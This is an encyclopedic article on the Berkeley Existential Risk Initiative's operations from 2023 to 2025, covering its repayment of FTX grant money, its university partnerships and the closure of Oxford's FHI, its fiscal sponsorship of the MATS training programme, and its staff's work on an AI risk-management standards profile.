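# The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative after FTX, 2023 to 2025

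## What BERI does, and how it returned its FTX money

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a small US public charity that does administrative work for researchers who study existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's long-term potential. Much of this research concerns AI, and most of the researchers work at universities. BERI hires people, buys equipment and pays expenses for them when their universities would be slow to do so or can't. Between 2023 and 2025, BERI returned the money it had received from the failed crypto exchange FTX, lost one of its first partners when Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed, and housed a training programme for AI safety researchers called MATS.

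Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, incorporated the charity in February 2017, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Critch asked the Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of donations for work on humanity's long-run prospects, for $50,000. The fund's manager handed over everything it held, $14,838, and found the rest elsewhere. The manager's reasoning, in Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017), was that a body independent of any one university could serve several research groups and move faster than a university can. For its first couple of years BERI was a grantmaker as well. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave about $5 million to its grants programme in December 2017. BERI handed off Tallinn's grantmaking in 2019 and Sawyer Bernath took over the charity in 2020, as EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records. (The EA Forum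 is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. A good deal of BERI's paper trail is there.)

### Hiring an assistant through BERI

Even a research group at a rich university can need a charity to buy things for it. Bernath, who posts on the forum as "sawyer", gave examples in *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (2022): hiring a research assistant for a month at two days' notice, paying a monthly software subscription, paying a contractor abroad, and buying from a supplier the university does not deal with. None of these is expensive, but each can take up a week of a researcher's time, and Bernath counted morale among the benefits of having BERI handle them. *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators* (2023), a call for applicants by Bernath and a colleague, Elizabeth Cooper,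 added food and an Uber account to the list.

A robotics professor might want an assistant for ten hours a week over six months. To hire one through the university, the lab might have to get a new position approved, advertise it on the university's terms and wait for the personnel office. With BERI, the slow step happens only once, when the professor applies for support and BERI decides whether the group's research fits its mission. After that, the professor tells BERI what the work is, and the hours and rate. BERI signs the contract and pays the assistant, who takes instructions from the professor. The lab pays no fee. Donors cover the cost through general donations to BERI or donations for that particular group.

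An assistant hired this way is paid by BERI but has no part in running it. Cooper wrote in *BERI is Hiring*, an October 2024 post, that most of BERI's employees and contractors work with the research groups it supports, and only the "core" staff run the organisation. BERI had two core staff at the start of that year, according to *BERI's 2024 Goals and Predictions*.

Most of BERI's money is also set aside for particular purposes. At the end of 2023, donors had restricted $5.4 million of its $6.1 million in net assets, according to Siviq's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a copy of the charity's annual tax return. That is awkward when a funder's money turns out to be bad, because the grant may be meant for somebody else's research project.

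### The grant and the bankruptcy

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the best-known donors in effective altruism. FTX and its affiliates gave about $190 million to explicitly philanthropic causes, by the count in *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*. Some of that money went through the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022. By July of that year, BERI had received $100,000 from the fund, according to the EA Forum entry, last edited by Bernath. This was a small part of the roughly $17 million BERI had raised by then.

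On 11 November 2022, FTX filed for bankruptcy and the Future Fund's staff announced that they had resigned. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at the hedge fund Alameda Research. Some grantees began trying to repay their grants before anyone could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report.

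They feared clawback, the legal recovery of payments that a company made before it became insolvent. Clawback can apply even if the recipient did nothing wrong. In the United States, a bankrupt company's estate can generally recover payments made to creditors in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, and transfers made in the two years before it for which the company got nothing of comparable value. A charitable grant fits the second category almost perfectly, and the Future Fund had existed for only nine months, so every grant it made fell within the two years.

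### Whether to give it back unasked

On the day of the filing, Bernath asked in *Under what conditions should FTX grantees voluntarily return their grants?* (2022) whether it might be morally right to return a grant even if the law lets the grantee keep it. Bernath wanted the discussion to start before the basic facts were known, because grantees would later have strong motives to find reasons for keeping their grants.

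Ten minutes after posting the question, Bernath commented on BERI's own grant. (The forum profile of sawyer identifies the writer as BERI's former executive director, so Bernath would have to decide what to do with the money.) Bernath expected to return the grant if it had come from conduct Bernath considered immoral, "even if that meant cancelling the projects it funded". But FTX had presumably earned some of its profits honestly, and Bernath could not see, even in theory, how to tell whether BERI's $100,000 came from those profits or the bad ones.

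Brad West took the opposite view in the thread, arguing that a grantee who had no part in the fraud, and whom no court had ordered to pay, should keep the money because it would do far more good in a well-chosen project than in the hands of the average FTX customer. Another commenter, Ruby, thought this was uncomfortably close to the reasoning that leads people into fraud. Ruby argued that someone given money stolen from a bank may not keep it just because they would spend it better than the bank's customers. West replied that fraud destroys the trust that lets a society function, a harm so large that good works almost never outweigh it, but that an innocent grantee destroys no trust by keeping a grant.

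A commenter posting as Jason gave the most careful reply. If someone steals a car and gives it to a friend, the friend can't keep it because they need it more. On Jason's account, the owner's claim survives however many hands the car passes through, until someone gives fair value for it without any reason for suspicion. This answers Geoffrey Miller's worry that if the taint passes from FTX to the Future Fund to a grantee, it should also pass to the grantee's landlord and grocer. The landlord can keep the rent because he supplied a flat in return, while a charity with unspent cash has not yet supplied anything. Jason also allowed that a grant made from honest money stays legitimate whatever the donor does afterwards, so it mattered when FTX's wrongdoing began, and nobody in the thread knew that date.

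Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety writer, compared a grantee with a power company that had sold FTX electricity and owes nothing back because the electricity is gone. The analogy seems to support West, but Yudkowsky's position was nearer to Jason's than it suggests. *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks*, an argument for helping the estate, reads his longer post as mainly about money that grantees had already spent or earned, and in the thread he accepted that a grantee who could no longer do the work might reasonably return some or all of the money. The remaining disagreement was about unspent money, and there I think Jason has the stronger argument. West's case depends on treating the depositors' property as available for whatever use does the most good, and West would not have accepted that reasoning from FTX.

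The question was harder for grantees who would struggle to repay, such as one in the thread who was paying rent out of a grant and had no other job. A commenter on *If you received FTX grant money you should return it* argued that a duty on every grantee to repay would, in such cases, only replace one blameless victim with another, and that repaying was then admirable but not obligatory. Michael St Jules proposed that large funders pay on the grantees' behalf. RavenclawPrefect pointed out that someone faced hardship either way, since FTX depositors were also short of the money, and guessed that the typical person who lost $10,000 there was hurt more by the loss than a typical grantee would be by repaying the same amount.

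The mechanics of repayment were probably decisive in November 2022. Miller asked whose bank account the money should go to. A grantee who sent it to the wrong place might help no customers, and might then face a court order to pay the same amount again. Bernath agreed that returning the money to the people who had done the wrong would be "pretty bad". Jaime Sevilla countered that repayment would at least be a credible signal that the movement did not profit from fraud, and would give it a reason to examine its donors more closely next time.

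At least one grantee began returning its money before the mechanics of repayment were settled. Topos Institute's *Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation* (2022), dated eight days after the bankruptcy, announced that the mathematics research group had begun returning all of the $30,000 it had received in August 2022 to help pay for an event.

### The settlement and the $389,745

BERI settled with the estate. Cooper, by then deputy director, shared the outcome on the EA Forum on 12 February 2024 in a post titled "BERI Returns All FTX Funds", partly because many of the forum's readers had taken FTX money and might face clawback. The settlement was not quite the voluntary return that Bernath had asked about in 2022, but it resolved Miller's practical objections because BERI now had a lawful recipient for the money and an agreement with that recipient.

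BERI probably returned $389,745 of FTX money. It entered that amount as "return of grant funds" on its 2023 tax return (Form 990), which Siviq reproduces. The entry does not name the funder, so the link to FTX is unconfirmed.

The timing fits, because BERI keeps its accounts on an accrual basis, recording a cost when it becomes liable for it, not when it pays. A debt to the estate that BERI recognised in late 2023 and paid around the time of the February announcement would therefore fall in the 2023 accounts. BERI's unpaid bills and accrued expenses rose from $224,433 to $875,684 during 2023, though other costs could explain the increase.

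The $389,745 is nearly four times the $100,000 figure on the EA Forum. The simplest explanation is that the forum figure stops at July 2022. FTX made grants after that, including one to Topos in August, and it gave through more than one channel, so BERI could have received more in the four months before the collapse. The $389,745 could also combine the FTX repayment with unspent money that BERI returned to another funder. I think later FTX grants are more likely, but I'm not very confident.

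Whatever its origin, the returned grant equalled more than half of the $697,155 that BERI held free of donors' restrictions at the end of the year. BERI recorded all of it as a management cost, which distorts a figure that donors like to look at. Management costs made up nearly 11% of BERI's spending in 2023, but would have been about 5% without the returned grant.

### What other grantees repaid

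The biggest repayment in effective altruism came from Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other well-known projects. Together they paid the estate $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate*. That is almost seventy times the sum on BERI's tax return. Like BERI, Effective Ventures faced the difficulty of holding money that donors had given for particular projects. Zachary Robinson, who ran the American charity, said that every dollar of the settlement came either originally from FTX or from a donor who knew about the payment and supported it. While the American settlement still needed a court's approval, a reply in *habryka's Quick takes* similarly assured donors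 that new donations would not go towards it.

Full repayment was common among the grantees that made their terms public. Stanford University promised to return its FTX gifts "in their entirety" after talks with the estate's lawyers (Pollard and Randles, 2023). The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, returned its grant in 2024 after subtracting legal and administrative expenses, according to its *Funding from FTX*.

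The estate also stood to recover nearly all of a $1.5 million grant that GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, had directed to its top charities in May 2022, before the collapse. The estate asked GiveWell for half, less costs, and GiveWell paid $625,000 in May 2024 out of its own unrestricted funds. The estate asked the New Ventures Fund, which had passed the FTX money to GiveWell, for the other half. Going by these cases, BERI got roughly the usual deal. Charities that negotiated smaller repayments had less reason to publicize them, so the usual deal may have been more lenient than these cases suggest.

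BERI could have stalled. The estate's lawyers went after the largest donations first and concluded that the smallest were not worth the cost of pursuing, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, an EA Forum post on the findings of the bankruptcy's independent examiner. They had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing any of them. US law also gave them only two years from the bankruptcy to bring clawback cases. That deadline passed without an extension in November 2024, nine months after BERI settled. According to Longterm Wiki, American grantees were then probably safe if the estate had not sued them and they had not signed an agreement to extend the time limit. A grantee with a small enough grant may therefore have kept all of it by waiting.

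By then the depositors' position had also changed. In May 2024 most FTX customers were due to receive about 118% of their claims, according to Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024). That figure overstates their recovery, because the estate valued the claims at the depressed crypto prices of November 2022. Hedge funds and other investors who had bought customers' claims, some for a few cents on the dollar, gained the most. Some of the money that charities returned will have gone to these investors. Yudkowsky had advised grantees to keep the money until they knew that repayments were reaching the customers who had lost out, and that caution looks better now than it did in 2022. The Alignment Research Center had said that it might reconsider its decision to return its grant if customers unexpectedly got everything back, but it returned the grant anyway.

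## University partners before and after the Future of Humanity Institute closed

Most of BERI's partners are university research groups, and their number grew quickly in these years. But the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), BERI's early partner at Oxford, closed in April 2024, four years after its faculty stopped it from hiring or raising money. BERI exists to get around such obstacles, so FHI's closure suggests there are limits to how much an outside charity can help.

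### Applying, and the trial stage

BERI calls each partnership a "collaboration". It advertised for new partners on the EA Forum once a year from 2020 to 2023, according to the forum's list of posts about BERI. The 2020 call was open to any research group or individual researcher working on "long-termist" projects, meaning those aimed at humanity's distant future. In 2023, Cooper and Bernath invited only university groups and individual academics, and gave them about seven weeks to apply.

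The 2023 call was for "trial" collaborators. In its 2024 tax return, reproduced by Siviq, BERI describes trial collaborations as similar to its main ones but smaller, more exploratory and spread over a wider variety of academic groups. BERI spent $3,732,201 on main collaborations and $196,602 on trials in 2024.

BERI gave no rule for moving from a trial to the main programme in either the 2023 call or the tax return. The move probably depends heavily on funding. BERI can buy software for a trial group out of general donations, but a large purchase or a full-time employee usually requires a donor who wants to support that particular group. The number of trials also depends partly on donors. Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, gave $70,000 to enlarge the 2024 intake, more than a third of what BERI spent on trials that year.

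Once accepted, a group deals with BERI's tiny core staff. Cooper wrote in *BERI is Hiring* that she had spent 35% of her time over the previous year directly supporting university partners, which included check-in calls, hiring rounds, purchases, payments and reimbursements. BERI had 37 partner groups in January 2024, so if she worked 40 hours a week, each group got about 23 minutes of her time a week on average. Bernath's time would raise that figure, and some groups must have taken far more than others. Still, the average partner can't have needed BERI's help very often.

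### What partners got

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an AI safety centre at UC Berkeley, was among BERI's first partners. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave BERI money to support CHAI because it thought universities often struggle to spend flexibly on technical and administrative help. Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists a later and much larger grant of $1,126,160 for BERI to help CHAI set up its own computing cluster and hire a part-time administrator for it. At the end of 2024 BERI owned equipment that had cost $708,508, and it charged all of that year's depreciation to its programmes. Much of this equipment may well be CHAI's cluster.

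Some of BERI's help to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) came from Cooper herself. According to CSER's *Elizabeth Cooper*, she was a visiting researcher there from March 2024 to February 2025 and was to work with its managers on fundraising, diversity and building up the field.

Princeton's Safe Robotics Laboratory wanted someone to help with research operations, publications and outreach. BERI, which can handle hiring for labs, advertised the job in April 2026 at ten hours a week and $35 to $50 an hour, for an initial six months. It expected to extend the contract, but only if fundraising went well.

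BERI supported Kevin Esvelt's Sculpting Evolution group at MIT, for which Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme gave BERI $100,000 in March 2022, according to Longterm Wiki. BERI also supported single projects and events. It received $40,000 for a dataset that Samuel Bowman of New York University was building for research on aligning language models, and $35,000 for a retreat where Anca Dragan's Berkeley lab would discuss the risks of advanced AI.

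In many of these cases, a funder already liked the project and used BERI as a convenient way to pay for it. That makes it harder to say how much BERI itself contributed, since the funder might have found another way to fund it.

### Asking the partners

In January 2022, BERI sent 58 collaborators an anonymous survey about the difference its help had made. They included at least one person from each of its 14 university collaborations at the time, and 28 replied. On average, they estimated that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened otherwise. They thought another 54% would have happened, but more slowly or with more of their own time and effort, which leaves about a tenth for which BERI made little difference.

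Respondents also estimated that BERI had made 1% of projects slower or more difficult. That average comes from one person who answered 20% and 22 who answered zero. (Five people skipped the question.)

All these figures give each respondent equal weight, so a professor who had used BERI twice counted as much as a centre that used it every week. BERI pointed out that the averages assume it works on the same number of projects with every collaborator, which it does not. Respondents also decided for themselves what a "project" was, so a small workshop could count as much as a year of research.

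The 54% figure is easier to believe than the 35% figure. A lab manager who received BERI's free help knows how long the university takes to approve a contractor, and can say with some confidence that BERI was faster. It is harder to know that a project would never have happened without BERI. Academics often put up with delays, and someone who wanted a project badly enough might have found another charity or eventually pushed the request through the university.

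The respondents also had an interest in BERI's survival. Anonymity let them criticise BERI without embarrassment, but a good result would help BERI raise money and keep helping them for free. The people who replied may have been the most enthusiastic. If everyone who didn't reply would have answered "none", the 35% would drop to about 17%. BERI had also deliberately favoured people it had helped recently, so anyone who had tried BERI and given up was less likely to receive the survey. This matters most for the 1%, because frustrated users would have been the ones to report that BERI slowed them down.

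The survey doesn't show whether the help was worth what donors paid for it. Respondents got the help for free, so they never had to weigh it against its price. BERI could learn more by asking partners what they would pay, or by checking how many of the applicants it narrowly turned down went ahead with their projects anyway.

The written comments were positive. Asked what they disliked, one person wrote, "There isn't more of it". Another said that BERI's advice was good about 90% of the time. Someone who had left an organisation that BERI supported complained that their work no longer qualified for BERI's help. They had to move its operations elsewhere and would have liked to stay with BERI for longer. At least in that case, BERI's help depended on belonging to a partner group, so a researcher whose group closed could lose the group and BERI's help at the same time.

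BERI surveyed its collaborators again in 2024. The 2022 results are from before FTX collapsed and FHI closed, when the programme was much smaller.

### From 14 groups to "115+"

BERI had 14 university collaborations when it sent out the survey. Six months later it had 22 research groups (Bernath, *BERI is hiring a Deputy Director*, 2022). By January 2024 it had 37, and BERI (2024) reported that it had taken on twice as many new collaborators in 2023 as in any earlier year. Cooper joined in spring 2023, which raised the full-time core staff from one to two.

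The next figure comes from April 2026, when BERI advertised "115+ active collaborations across 15 countries". That is about three times the 37 university groups of January 2024, but the two numbers probably don't count the same thing. On its 2026 website, BERI uses a similar number, "over 115", for the research groups and projects it has "supported", which include fellowship programmes and policy initiatives as well as university labs.

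It is also unclear from the website whether all of these partnerships are still running. On the same page, BERI says it has supported more than 150 groups and projects. It may have had over 150 partners since 2017, of which about 115 remain active, or it may have updated one number and not the other.

BERI also changed how it described itself. An earlier version of its home page listed university research groups as its primary focus. The 2026 version lists university collaborations alongside fiscally sponsored projects, for which BERI receives and manages money because they have no charitable status of their own. The MATS training programme was one of the larger projects BERI housed.

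BERI uses the label "university" loosely in its accounts. In 2024 it granted $250,000 to the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, a non-profit in San Diego. Apart from its grant to MATS itself, BERI recorded only $111,600 of grants under the MATS programme and $54,600 under trial collaborations. The $250,000 grant is too large to be part of either total, so BERI almost certainly recorded it under the main university programme.

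The number of university groups BERI helped clearly grew, from 14 to 37 in two years on a fairly consistent definition. The later figure shows that BERI was a much larger operation by 2026, but not how many university groups it was then helping.

### FHI and the Oxford freeze

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005. Its researchers did much of the early academic work on existential risk, and it had about 40 staff just before the pandemic. Anders Sandberg, who worked there, wrote a history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), which he warns is neither unbiased nor complete. The history gives FHI's side of a long dispute with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute.

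FHI had plenty of money by the end. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, part of what was then the largest donation in the faculty's history. FHI never spent a large part of that grant, because the faculty had little capacity to process new hires and later froze hiring. Even small sums were slow to arrive. One of FHI's administrators invented a joke unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing the 308 emails it had taken to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

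In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. This made a charity like BERI more valuable, because it could help FHI without a new university post or lengthy correspondence. BERI could employ an assistant and let FHI's researchers direct the work, and donors who could no longer give to FHI through the faculty could give to BERI for FHI's benefit.

It is unclear how much FHI used BERI in this way. BERI's *Mission* (2021) named FHI as a partner, along with CHAI and CSER, but described BERI's help only in general terms, as flexible funding, services and resources. Sandberg does not mention BERI in the account of FHI's final years. Sandberg quotes Bostrom, who credited FHI's own administrators with keeping it going and recalled one of them working 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks on end. This suggests that the administrators still had a heavy workload, even if BERI was taking on some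 of their work.

BERI could spend new donations on FHI's behalf and pay research assistants. However efficiently it worked, though, it had no access to the millions already in Oxford's accounts, could not give researchers Oxford posts, and had no say over whether the faculty kept the institute open.

The freeze weakened FHI over several years. Its lead researchers and most of a promising group of junior researchers left. Its largest team, which worked on AI governance, had already left in 2021 to become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. According to Sandberg, the team wanted to escape the faculty's restrictions. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

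Many of the people who left joined new non-profits. It is not clear whether BERI had been paying any of them, or what happened to any projects it was supporting at FHI when the institute closed. The complaint in the 2022 survey suggests that people who left a partner group may have had to find another organisation to handle their administration. Those who joined an independent non-profit would have needed BERI less, because they no longer had to work around a university.

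### Whether BERI's partners then changed

BERI's university partners became more American over these years, but the change began well before FHI closed, and Oxford and Cambridge remained partners. In 2020 BERI named UC Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge as the universities where it had worked. Stanford and MIT had joined the list by its May 2022 call, two years before the closure. For 2024, BERI listed main collaborations at Oxford, Cambridge and five American universities (UC Berkeley, MIT, Stanford, Princeton and UMass Amherst).

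In October 2024, six months after FHI closed, BERI was supporting another Oxford group, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The initiative belongs to the Oxford Martin School, which had provided FHI's initial funding. Oxford's place on the 2024 list may therefore refer to more than FHI's last few months.

BERI's tax returns provide the best evidence that it reduced its support for groups abroad. Its foreign grants fell by more than half, from $618,336 in 2023 to $286,000 in 2024, the year FHI closed. FHI is an unlikely cause of the drop. The faculty had barred it from raising money since 2020, so BERI would have had trouble paying it a large grant in 2023, and FHI had lost most of its researchers by then. With totals this small, the end of one or two large grants to other groups could account for the whole drop.

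Europe received $254,933 of the 2024 grant total, according to Siviq, but the tax authority counts the United Kingdom as part of Europe, so there is no separate figure for British groups.

Foreign grants are also a poor measure of what BERI does abroad, because most of its help for universities is services. When BERI hires an assistant for a lab in another country, the wages don't count as a grant. In 2024 it spent $343,498 on services outside the United States through its collaborations programme, more than it gave in foreign grants, and it reported 33 people working abroad, 25 of them in Europe. If BERI switched from giving a group grants to paying the group's contractors directly, the grant total would fall even though the group lost no support.

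## MATS, AI standards and other projects housed at BERI

In 2023 BERI spent more on ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme, than on all its university partners combined. MATS brings people new to AI safety research to Berkeley for about ten weeks and pairs them with experienced mentors. It became a separate charity in 2024 and soon had a bigger income than BERI. BERI also passed large sums to other organisations and employed a small team that wrote guidance on managing the risks of AI.

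### How MATS came to BERI

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative ran MATS at first, and BERI already had donations for that group. The grants database Grantable lists the group among the purposes of a 2021 gift from Founders Pledge to BERI. In November 2021, Open Philanthropy gave BERI its first money for MATS, $195,000 for a two-month programme in which students would research how to align AI systems with human intentions.

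The second cohort cost far more than the first. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,008,127 for it and $2,047,268 for the third. It recommended two more grants in 2023, of $428,942 in June and $2,641,368 in November. Altogether, BERI received about $6.3 million from Open Philanthropy for the programme, which had begun as a small collaboration with Stanford.

MATS Research, the charity that now runs the programme, describes the old arrangement as fiscal sponsorship. BERI's payroll in 2023 included both MATS co-directors, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, and each earned slightly more than Bernath, who ran BERI.

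BERI's largest expense that year was travel, at $1,573,815, and it spent another $434,406 on premises. The tax return does not divide these costs by programme, but MATS probably accounts for much of both. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues' *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* explains that the programme paid for scholars' housing and office space and reimbursed their travel and computing costs.

The scholars' living allowances came from another charity, AI Safety Support, and were $30 an hour in the winter of 2023–24. At 40 hours a week for ten weeks, 63 scholars would cost $756,000, which is close to the $732,631 that Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Support for that cohort. BERI therefore seems to have paid for staff, housing and office space, while AI Safety Support paid most of the scholars. BERI may also have paid some people directly, since it recorded $541,552 of grants under MATS in 2023.

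MATS took 60 scholars in the summer of 2023 and 63 the following winter, when 429 people applied. Rocket and colleagues report that a shortage of money kept the winter cohort smaller than its mentors wanted. MATS and AI Safety Support had cut the allowance from $40 an hour after former scholars said they would have taken part for less, and the savings paid for about 18 more people.

### MATS's share of the spending

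BERI divides its programme spending into three parts on its tax returns, which Siviq reproduces.

| Programme | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | $3,722,621 (60%) | $3,219,325 (45%) |
| Main university collaborations | $2,262,810 (36%) | $3,732,201 (52%) |
| Trial collaborations | $220,664 (4%) | $196,602 (3%) |
| Total | $6,206,095 | $7,148,128 |

The 2024 spending figure for MATS overstates BERI's involvement. It includes $1,633,000 in grants, nearly all of which must be the $1,521,400 grant that BERI separately lists to MATS Research, MATS's new charity. That grant made up almost half of BERI's 2024 spending on MATS. Without it, MATS accounted for about 30% of BERI's programme spending.

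Excluding grants, BERI's spending on MATS fell by half, from about $3.2 million to $1.6 million. That is still a lot for a project that was supposed to have left BERI. The winter cohort was in Berkeley in early 2024, so BERI was probably still paying many of MATS's bills while the new charity got going.

### Leaving BERI

The separation took several months. MATS Research's *Financial Transparency* describes BERI as its sponsor "prior to 2024" and lists a payment of $1,000 from BERI on 29 January 2024. BERI sent another $499,000 four days later, which suggests the first payment was a test of the bank details. It sent $500,000 in May, another $500,000 in June, and a final $450,000 in March 2025.

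The 2024 payments on that list add up to $1,500,000, which is $21,400 less than the grant on BERI's tax return. The list covers cash, so the figure on the tax return may include something else BERI gave MATS, such as equipment, but neither charity explains the difference.

In May 2024 MATS was still asking donors to give through BERI. By June it could take large grants itself. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research* records a $3,382,029 grant made directly to the new charity for its next two cohorts. Neither MATS co-director was among the employees BERI reported paying more than $100,000 in 2024. At their 2023 salaries, both would have earned more than that by the end of September, so they had almost certainly left BERI's payroll by then.

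MATS Research does not give a reason for the split on its transparency page, but the programme's size would have been a sufficient reason. A host lets a new project take tax-deductible donations, hire people and sign leases before it has its own charitable status or accountant. Once the project has dozens of scholars, several staff and a budget in the millions, it can afford its own, and the host's control matters more. BERI's three-member board was legally responsible for MATS's contracts and employees, although someone else decided how the programme should work. An independent MATS could have its own board, set its own pay and apply to funders in its own name.

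The host also has reasons to want a large project to leave. A dispute with one MATS scholar or landlord could have taken money or time that BERI needed for its university partners. BERI's one or two core staff were also overseeing a project that spent about $70,000 a week in 2023.

MATS grew quickly after leaving BERI. In 2024, its first year of independence, it took in $6.3 million, according to Impala's charity profile *MATS RESEARCH INC*. That was more than BERI's revenue of $5.8 million, though almost a quarter of MATS's income was the money BERI sent it. In 2025 MATS Research received about $20 million from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. While raising money for 2026, Kidd wrote on the EA Forum that MATS was supporting 100 fellows twice a year and wanted to run a third programme in the autumn.

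Leaving BERI did not make MATS less dependent on its main funder, Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's grants made up about 96% of the cash donations MATS lists for 2025.

### What BERI lost

BERI lost a large flow of donations, but donors had given most of that money for MATS, so BERI could not have spent it on anything else. The handover helps explain BERI's $1.8 million deficit in 2024, because BERI had probably recorded much of the money as income the year before.

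The more lasting cost to a host is its own overheads, which don't shrink in proportion when a project leaves. BERI still needed an accountant, insurance and people to run payroll. Excluding returned grants, its management costs rose from about $353,000 in 2023 to $397,000 in 2024. Many fiscal sponsors cover such costs by charging each project a percentage of its income, and lose that fee when the project leaves. If BERI charged MATS a fee, it replaced that income from other sources. Its revenue from services more than doubled in 2024, to $673,250.

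BERI's other work also grew. Spending on its main university programme rose by 65% that year, or by 46% excluding grants, so BERI's total spending was higher even after MATS began to leave.

MATS's departure also explains the fall in BERI's foreign grants in 2024 better than FHI's closure does. BERI's grants inside the United States totaled $228,976 in 2023. Even if all of that was for MATS, at least $312,576 of MATS's grants must have gone abroad. That is half of BERI's foreign grants for 2023 and nearly as much as the entire 2024 drop. The money most likely went to London, where some scholars continued their research after Berkeley. Grantable lists "MATS London" among the purposes of an $881,000 gift to BERI.

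### Writing standards for general-purpose AI

Anthony Barrett, a senior policy analyst, was BERI's best-paid employee in both 2023 and 2024, though he had no part in running it. He earned $231,045 in 2024, according to Siviq. Barrett and another BERI employee, Nada Madkour, worked with UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) on standards for managing the risks of AI.

They started from a voluntary framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. NIST groups the work under four headings: "govern" (decide who is responsible for risks), "map" (work out how people will use the system and what could go wrong), "measure" (test for those risks and track them) and "manage" (act on the results). NIST calls a version of the framework adapted to one industry or technology a "profile", and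 encourages others to write them.

Barrett and colleagues at Berkeley wrote a profile for general-purpose AI, meaning models with many uses, such as those behind chatbots. They published the first full version in November 2023 and version 1.1 in January 2025. The profile keeps NIST's four headings and adds guidance under them, but it is Berkeley's document and has no legal force.

General-purpose models need extra guidance because their developers can't list all the uses in advance. A bank that builds a system to score loan applications knows who will use it and can test whether it treats applicants fairly. The developer of a large language model may supply a bank, a hospital and someone trying to write malware, and won't know most of what they do with the model. Companies that build products on the model know more about the users but can't inspect how the developer trained it.

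The profile therefore recommends that developers take on the risks they are best placed to assess rather than leave them to customers. Before building or releasing a model, a developer should identify likely misuse and consider whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe. It should set limits on the risk it will accept, bring in people to attack the model and look for dangerous behaviour, and track serious risks even when nobody has a good way to measure them. It should revisit these steps each time it decides whether to continue to the next stage of development or release.

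Setting limits in advance is probably the most useful of these requests, because a company that has already paid for a model has a strong motive to find its risks acceptable. NIST leaves organisations to decide how much risk to tolerate. The profile puts more pressure on developers to decide, and to treat some risks as unacceptable, but it can't make a company set a strict limit or keep to it. A developer could follow the process carefully and still release a model that most people would consider too dangerous.

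BERI employed the standards researchers. According to Good Ventures, in February 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $713,000 to BERI for the standards work and made an additional grant to CLTC for related work. BERI's tax returns don't list the team separately, and BERI probably counts it as a university collaboration. The arrangement resembles the one for the robotics professor's part-time assistant, except that these employees were senior researchers who produced work under their own names.

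### The two grants of $250,000

BERI gave $2,062,055 to other US organisations in 2024, thirty times as much as in 2023. The MATS handover accounted for about three-quarters of it. Most of the rest went to the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI (IASEAI) and Stanford University, which received $250,000 each.

The IASEAI grant probably helped pay for the association's first conference, in Paris in February 2025. Cooper, posting on the EA Forum as elizabethcooper, defended the event against a complaint that few policymakers had attended. She said its funding "wasn't even secured until late 2024", when senior officials' calendars were often already full. She did not mention a grant from BERI, but the timing fits. BERI was also connected to the association through Stuart Russell, who leads both IASEAI and CHAI, BERI's longtime partner at Berkeley.

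The purpose of the Stanford grant is harder to guess. BERI had supported Stanford groups for years, and the grant could have paid for research, staff or an event at any of them.

BERI probably passed on money that donors had already given for these purposes. On its tax return, it describes both payments as a "Sub Grant Award", which normally means part of a grant from someone else. It used the same label for the MATS handover, which was certainly donors' money for MATS. The label alone is weak evidence, because BERI applied it to all five US organisations it listed in 2024. However, BERI has used other labels, such as "New Project Research" for a 2023 grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism.

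BERI's reserves are better evidence that the two grants of $250,000 came from restricted funds. Paying them from unrestricted funds would have used up most of the unrestricted money BERI held at the start of 2024, yet that money grew to $891,498 by the end of the year, while restricted funds fell by $2 million. BERI could have raised enough new unrestricted money to cover both grants, but that seems much less likely for a charity that gave up its main grantmaking programme in 2019.

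Even if the money was restricted, BERI may have had some say in who got it. BERI would have had to choose among dozens of groups if a donor gave money for AI safety work at universities, but would have had little to do beyond checking the paperwork and sending the money if the donor named IASEAI. The equal round sums look more like planned grants than leftover project balances, but it's unclear from the sums who planned them.

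The two smallest grants look more like BERI settling accounts. It paid $24,655 to SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit co-founded by Kevin Esvelt of MIT's Sculpting Evolution group. It also paid $16,000 to Rethink Priorities for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that MATS alumni helped to start. Apollo had no charitable status of its own at the time, so BERI sent the money to another fiscal sponsor.

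## Funding, staff and published plans

BERI doubled its spending in 2023, and in 2024 it spent $1.8 million more than it took in. It mostly covered the deficit with money that donors had given in earlier years. A more serious problem was that donors gave millions for the projects BERI served but very little for BERI itself.

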